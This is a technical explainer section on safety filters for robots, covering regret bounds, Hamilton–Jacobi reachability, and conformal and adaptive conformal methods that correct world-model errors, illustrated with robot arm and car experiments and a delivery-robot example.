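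The main results are limits on regret. For robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where the total reward of an episode is suitably limited, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The best earlier limit grew with $T^{2/3}$. To halve the average regret per episode, the new limit requires four times as many episodes and the old one eight times as many. Appel and Kosoy also improve an earlier result by Kosoy for a simpler problem, in which hypotheses are points in a vector space. The limit now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square.

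Part of the proof shows that a useful hypothesis can contain very little. Each robust MDP can be replaced by a reduced version that specifies only one recommended action for each state and a single lower limit on what that action achieves. An agent with low regret for all the reduced versions also has low regret for the originals.

These results are a long way from a working safety method. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt T$. Their lower bounds on regret don't match the upper bounds, although together they settle which problems an agent can learn at any rate of the form $T^p$ with $p$ below 1. The formula above also shrinks slowly with experience. With three states, two actions and ten steps per episode, it takes about two million episodes to fall to 0.05 per episode,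 even without its constants. An agent may do much better than its upper bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Low regret also allows early failures. An agent can lose every parcel in its first thousand episodes and still have low average regret after a million. The theory for MDPs assumes that each episode starts afresh. This is reasonable for lost parcels, but not for a robot that falls down the stairs, because it may still be damaged when the next episode starts.

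For the policy to keep a useful guarantee in the real environment, at least one useful hypothesis must still be true there. An engineer can always include a hypothesis that allows every possible environment, which is certain to be true, but its worst case is a reward of zero. Any narrower hypothesis guarantees more but can be false. Suppose one puts the gripper's success rate on first attempts at 0.77 or more. If the warehouse starts to receive mostly glossy parcels and the rate falls below 0.77, that hypothesis becomes false and its guarantee no longer holds.

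## Correcting the margin with errors observed during operation

The margins in the earlier sections are set before the robot starts work. Once it is working, the robot can compare each prediction with what happens next. If somebody waxes the floor of the long route, the change takes thousands of trips to show up in the success rate, but the first time the robot brakes, it slides further than its model predicted. Researchers have begun to build systems that use such errors to decide, many times a second, whether the robot's usual policy may stay in control.

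### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a task policy proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. The task policy can be a planner, a neural network or a person with a joystick. The filter consists of a value function, which estimates how far from failure the system can stay, and a fallback policy, which takes over when a proposed action scores too low.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a flight of stairs. Let $\ell(s)$ be its distance from the top step in meters, which becomes negative once the robot is over the edge. Engineers call $\ell$ the margin function. It describes how close a single state is to failure, so it is not the safety margin of the earlier sections, which compares a policy's worst-case value with a required level. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest distance the robot will ever reach if it does its best from now on. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that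 follows action $a$, then

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

A robot 2 m from the stairs that needs 1.5 m to stop has a value of 0.5. If it is going faster and needs 2.3 m to stop, its value is −0.3, and nothing it does will prevent the fall.

Before each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a small threshold $\delta$, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value, which here is braking. In control engineering, calculating $V$ is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. If the model $f$ is correct and the solution is exact, the filter keeps the robot safe whatever the task policy proposes.

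### Filters inside a world model

For many failures, nobody can write down $\ell$ or $f$. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of candy without spilling any. The paper's filter, LatentSafe, works in the latent space of a world model, the space of internal states into which the model compresses camera images. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to give positive scores to the safe ones and negative scores to the failed ones. This score is the margin function. It has no units, and a score of 2 doesn't mean a spill is twice as far away as at a score of 1.

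Reinforcement learning then trains the value function and the fallback policy on sequences that the world model generates, so this stage requires no further spills. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a sequence that ended in failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks started to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced how often a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

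If the world model predicts several possible next states, LatentSafe averages their values. An action that is equally likely to lead to a state valued at 1.0 or −0.2 therefore scores 0.4 and may go ahead, even though it makes failure inevitable half the time. Nakamura and colleagues mention conditional value at risk, or the worst of several samples, as more cautious ways to account for randomness.

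Epistemic uncertainty is the larger problem. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly solved value function would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained the model on a simulated car that never turned right, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn would avoid a collision. That error makes the filter too cautious, but other errors can make it miss danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into a forbidden area missing from the world model's training data. The model predicts that the car then jumps out to a safe place, and a value function trained on such predictions learns that driving in is harmless.

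### Conformal prediction and unfamiliar transitions

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and their disagreement $u$, measured by the Jensen–Rényi divergence, becomes an extra state variable. The new margin function is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

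where $z$ is the latent state, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. It is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if the disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$. Because the value function looks ahead, the robot learns to turn back before it reaches a place where its model is unreliable.

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to set a limit for the next one. Suppose the robot has recorded 99 trips and given each a score, such as the largest error in its predicted braking distance. If the next trip is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 trips is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, so the 95th smallest past score is a valid 95% limit. For $N$ past scores and an allowed error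 of $\alpha$, the limit is the score with rank $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$, rounded up.

The method doesn't require a correct model or any particular distribution of errors. A poor model produces large errors, which raise the limit. But the 95% is an average over all trips. If the floor is wet on one day in ten, the limit could hold on 99% of dry trips and only 59% of wet ones. The 95% also applies only to new trips from the same source as the old ones. A conformal limit can therefore fail as soon as a new policy takes the robot to new places, whereas the general transfer guarantee covers every policy the planner might choose.

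Successive steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore score each recorded trajectory by a high percentile of its disagreement values and apply conformal prediction to those scores. With a chosen probability, no more than a chosen share of the transitions in a new trajectory will then have disagreement above $\epsilon$, provided that the trajectory comes from the same distribution as the training data.

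This limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar transitions go unnoticed, since the calibration data contain no such transitions. Seo and colleagues also point out that the model can wrongly predict a transition that counts as familiar, and that they have no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

In a test with a simulated car whose training data included no unsafe states, the filter with the calibrated threshold recognized 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognized to 43%. When the filter scored only the predicted state, instead of the transition that led to it, it recognized 56% of the unsafe states. One reason for this lower rate is that world models tend to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking ones, a drift that Berger and colleagues reported in *Biased Dreams*.

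In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions with no filter, with LatentSafe, and with UNISafe using each of four ways of detecting unfamiliar transitions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
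| UNISafe, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, density of the training data | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe. Seo and colleagues attribute its high success rate to a measure that isolates epistemic uncertainty, and they criticize the variance of the means for mixing in noise. Their table is less clear about safety, because the filter that used the variance had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe. That difference, two percentage points in 1,000 runs, could be due to chance. The variance filter also left 28% of tasks unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

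UNISafe was also tested on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. The training data consisted of 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures. When the arm replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, it failed less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

### Adaptive conformal inference

UNISafe's threshold stays fixed during operation. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the limit after every prediction and doesn't need exchangeable data. Let $q_t$ be the current limit, chosen so that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the past errors lies below it. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the new error exceeds the limit (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\lambda$, the update is

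$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which raises the limit, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, which lowers it. Four hits therefore cancel one miss. When $\alpha_t$ reaches 0, the limit becomes infinite and the next prediction has to be a hit. When $\alpha_t$ reaches 1, the limit drops so low that the next one has to be a miss. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

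$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T},$$

and the size of the right-hand side is at most $(\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda)/(\lambda T)$. If $\alpha_1$ equals the target of 0.2, this is $17/T$. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is between 18.3% and 21.7%. After 100 steps it could still be as high as 37%.

The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from, so the result also holds on a freshly waxed floor. But it doesn't limit when the misses occur, only how many there are. A rule that repeatedly set an infinite limit for four steps and then a limit that every error exceeds for one step would meet a target miss rate of one in five, yet be useless. Likewise, a robot that spends a fifth of its steps near the stairs could have all of its misses there.

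*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this update to a safety filter called ACoFi. For each action, ACoFi compares the safety value it predicted with the updated value it computes after the next observation. If predictions have been too optimistic, it raises the score that a proposed action must reach. In the long run, a task action leads to a value below the threshold on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps.

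ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, in runs of 1,000 steps. The value was negative on 140 steps per run with a fixed-threshold filter, 36 with ACoFi at $\alpha = 0.2$, and 20 with ACoFi at $\alpha = 0.1$. The car reached about one goal per run with either filter, compared with almost six without one.

Both the guarantee and these counts refer to the learned value function, not to actual collisions. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and say that ACoFi only decides when following the fallback policy looks like the better choice, without certifying that policy.

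### A radius from the observed error

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, object that both of the values ACoFi compares come from the same value function. If that function learned from a wrong world model, the two can agree while the robot heads for an accident. Cao and Bansal instead measure the error of the world model directly. At each step, the model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$, and an encoder then infers a latent state $z_t$ with the help of the new camera image. The error is the distance between them:

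$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|.$$

Adaptive conformal inference turns the past errors into a limit $q_{t+1}$ for the next one. The filter then scores the proposed action by the worst value within that distance of the predicted state:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{z}\, V(z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-\hat z_{t+1}\| \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max}).$$

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.40, the value falls by 0.5 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the threshold is 0.15. With a radius of 0.2, the worst value is 0.30 and the action goes ahead. If recent errors have widened the radius to 0.6, the worst value is 0.10 and the fallback policy takes over.

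The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to any physical state. Cao and Bansal set the cap by conformal prediction on whole trajectories, as Seo and colleagues do for their threshold. The filter starts with the radius $q_{\max}$ and becomes less restrictive as good predictions accumulate.

Their theorem combines the two steps. Let $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ be the share of errors in a calibration trajectory that may exceed the cap, and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ the allowed probability that a new trajectory breaks this rule. Let $m_T$ be the share of the first $T$ steps on which the error is larger than the radius the filter used. Both arm tests use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, as in the example above, so the term that shrinks with time is again $17/T$. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$,

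$$m_T \le \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{17}{T}.$$

With the settings used for the simulated arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the radius will be too small on at most 30% of the steps in a long run. For the real arm, with only 30 calibration trajectories, the limit is 45% of the steps, with 75% confidence. These guarantees are weak, so the case for the method depends mainly on its test results.

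### The slippery car

The clearest test uses a simulated car that must avoid an obstacle. The world model learned from 1,500 trajectories on an ordinary surface. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training.

UNISafe's ensemble score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and a map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside. The ensemble's networks had all learned from the same ordinary surface, so they made the same wrong prediction, and the score stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. ACoFi's score remained at zero for several steps because its updated values suggested that the car was getting safer, and this car also crashed. The gap between predicted and inferred states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car clear of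 the obstacle.

Waxing the floor could change how a delivery robot moves in response to a familiar command. An ensemble can warn that an input looks unlike the training data, but not that the environment now responds differently to a familiar input, because its networks make their predictions without using the observed outcome. A difference between the predicted and observed outcomes can reveal the change, even if the agent has only one network.

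### Tests on robot arms

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which were failures. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. They then deliberately introduced errors by doubling or halving the time step the world model assumed, or by feeding it camera images up to four steps old. Their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

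UNISafe had even fewer failures under these altered conditions, but it left many tasks unfinished. It kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback policy, until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than under normal conditions. Cao and Bansal attribute this partly to a task policy that never learned to resume after an interruption. They argue that an unfinished task does less harm than a failure, because the robot can still try again. By that argument, UNISafe could be the better choice where toppling a vase would do serious harm, since it toppled the fewest.

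The hardware test consisted of 480 runs in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. The arm replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under each of three conditions, with each of four filters. A good filter would prevent the failures and not intervene in the successes.

| Condition | Rescue of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Normal | All four filters rescued a significant number |
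| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many, LatentSafe and ACoFi few |
| Camera images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many as the next best |

The arm runs at 15 steps per second, so ten steps take two thirds of a second. Cao and Bansal suspect that UNISafe did poorly with old images because these still looked like its training data. With its search for the worst state, the method took 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this was fast enough for the arm.

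Because the arm replayed fixed sequences of actions, these runs don't show whether it could have completed its task after an intervention, or whether UNISafe would have stalled as it had in the simulation. With 20 recordings per condition, small differences between filters could easily be due to chance, but a twofold difference is less likely to be.

The same idea can work with an approximate physical model instead of a world model. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that becomes more cautious where the model doesn't match the robot's behavior. A small wheeled robot using this filter learned in the real world with minimal human intervention.

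### Where the correction falls short

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive, so it can become more cautious only after an error has appeared. Observed errors therefore protect the robot only when harmless errors come before the harmful one. Suppose the delivery robot needs 1.5 m to stop on the ordinary floor and 3 m on wax. If the wax begins 5 m before the stairs, the first errors appear while there is still room to stop. If it begins 2 m before the stairs and the robot arrives at full speed, the robot cannot stop in time. The radius is also small at that moment if the robot has just made a long series of good predictions.

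Covering the prediction error also doesn't guarantee safety. The radius allows for an error in the next state, but the value of that state still depends on the world model's predictions for all later states. Suppose the robot brakes over ten steps and slides 5 cm further than predicted on each. If its model predicts that it will stop 30 cm before the stairs, an allowance of 5 cm leaves an apparent margin of 25 cm, but the robot will slide 50 cm further than predicted and overshoot the edge by 20 cm. A robust value, as defined earlier, would allow for an error at every step. The fallback policy has the same weakness, because it learned to brake in the same inaccurate model.

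The calibration of $q_{\max}$ assumes that trajectories in operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. The filter's interventions can break this assumption by producing recovery movements that the calibration set may not contain. A changed floor also breaks it. If the errors then exceed $q_{\max}$, the radius stays too small even as the adaptive update raises $q_t$, because the filter uses the smaller of $q_t$ and $q_{\max}$.

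### When the observation is wrong too

Cao and Bansal treat the inferred state $z_t$ as the truth, although it comes from a learned encoder that also receives the prediction as an input. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) show that encoders can fail too. They trained a world model on video from 200 simulated tasks and tested it on ten others. The model's reconstructed images had a quality of 17 decibels on the new tasks, compared with 38 on familiar ones. Such a model may put the agent and the goal of an unfamiliar maze in the right places but fill in the walls of a maze from its training data. If the prediction contains the same false walls, the measured error can be small even though both are wrong.

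Hansen and Wang call this perceptual hallucination, and describe two other kinds. In one, the model ignores the agent's action and predicts a plausible video regardless. In the other, a longer prediction departs from what is physically possible, as when a lost ball jumps back into play in the video game Pong. They attribute all three mainly to gaps in the training data and propose three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

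- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes that image again
- how much the prediction shifts between the successive refinements by which the model produces it
- how much predictions from different random starting noise differ.

On 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the actual prediction error. That is high enough to find where the model predicts poorly, but it doesn't bound the error. All three signals use only the model's own predictions, not the next real image, so on the slippery surface they could miss the change for the same reason as the ensemble. *MEND* (2026) likewise scores the predicted latent state, patch by patch, and can move suspicious patches towards valid ones, but a valid-looking prediction can still be wrong if the floor has changed.

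The signals can also show where new data would help. Hansen and Wang let the agent seek out situations with a high first signal, collected 50 trajectories this way for each new task, and trained the model further on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, planning with the model scored 0.28 on the new tasks before this training and 0.33 after it, while random actions scored 0.12. Training on the same number of trajectories collected with random actions instead gave a score of only 0.23. Each score is based on just three episodes per task.

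Sending a simulated agent to the places its model predicts worst takes only computing time, but a real robot that did the same might drive straight to the stairs. Recordings of people controlling the agents by keyboard gave a score of 0.36, slightly more than the agent's own search, and a person can slow down before reaching the edge of the stairs.
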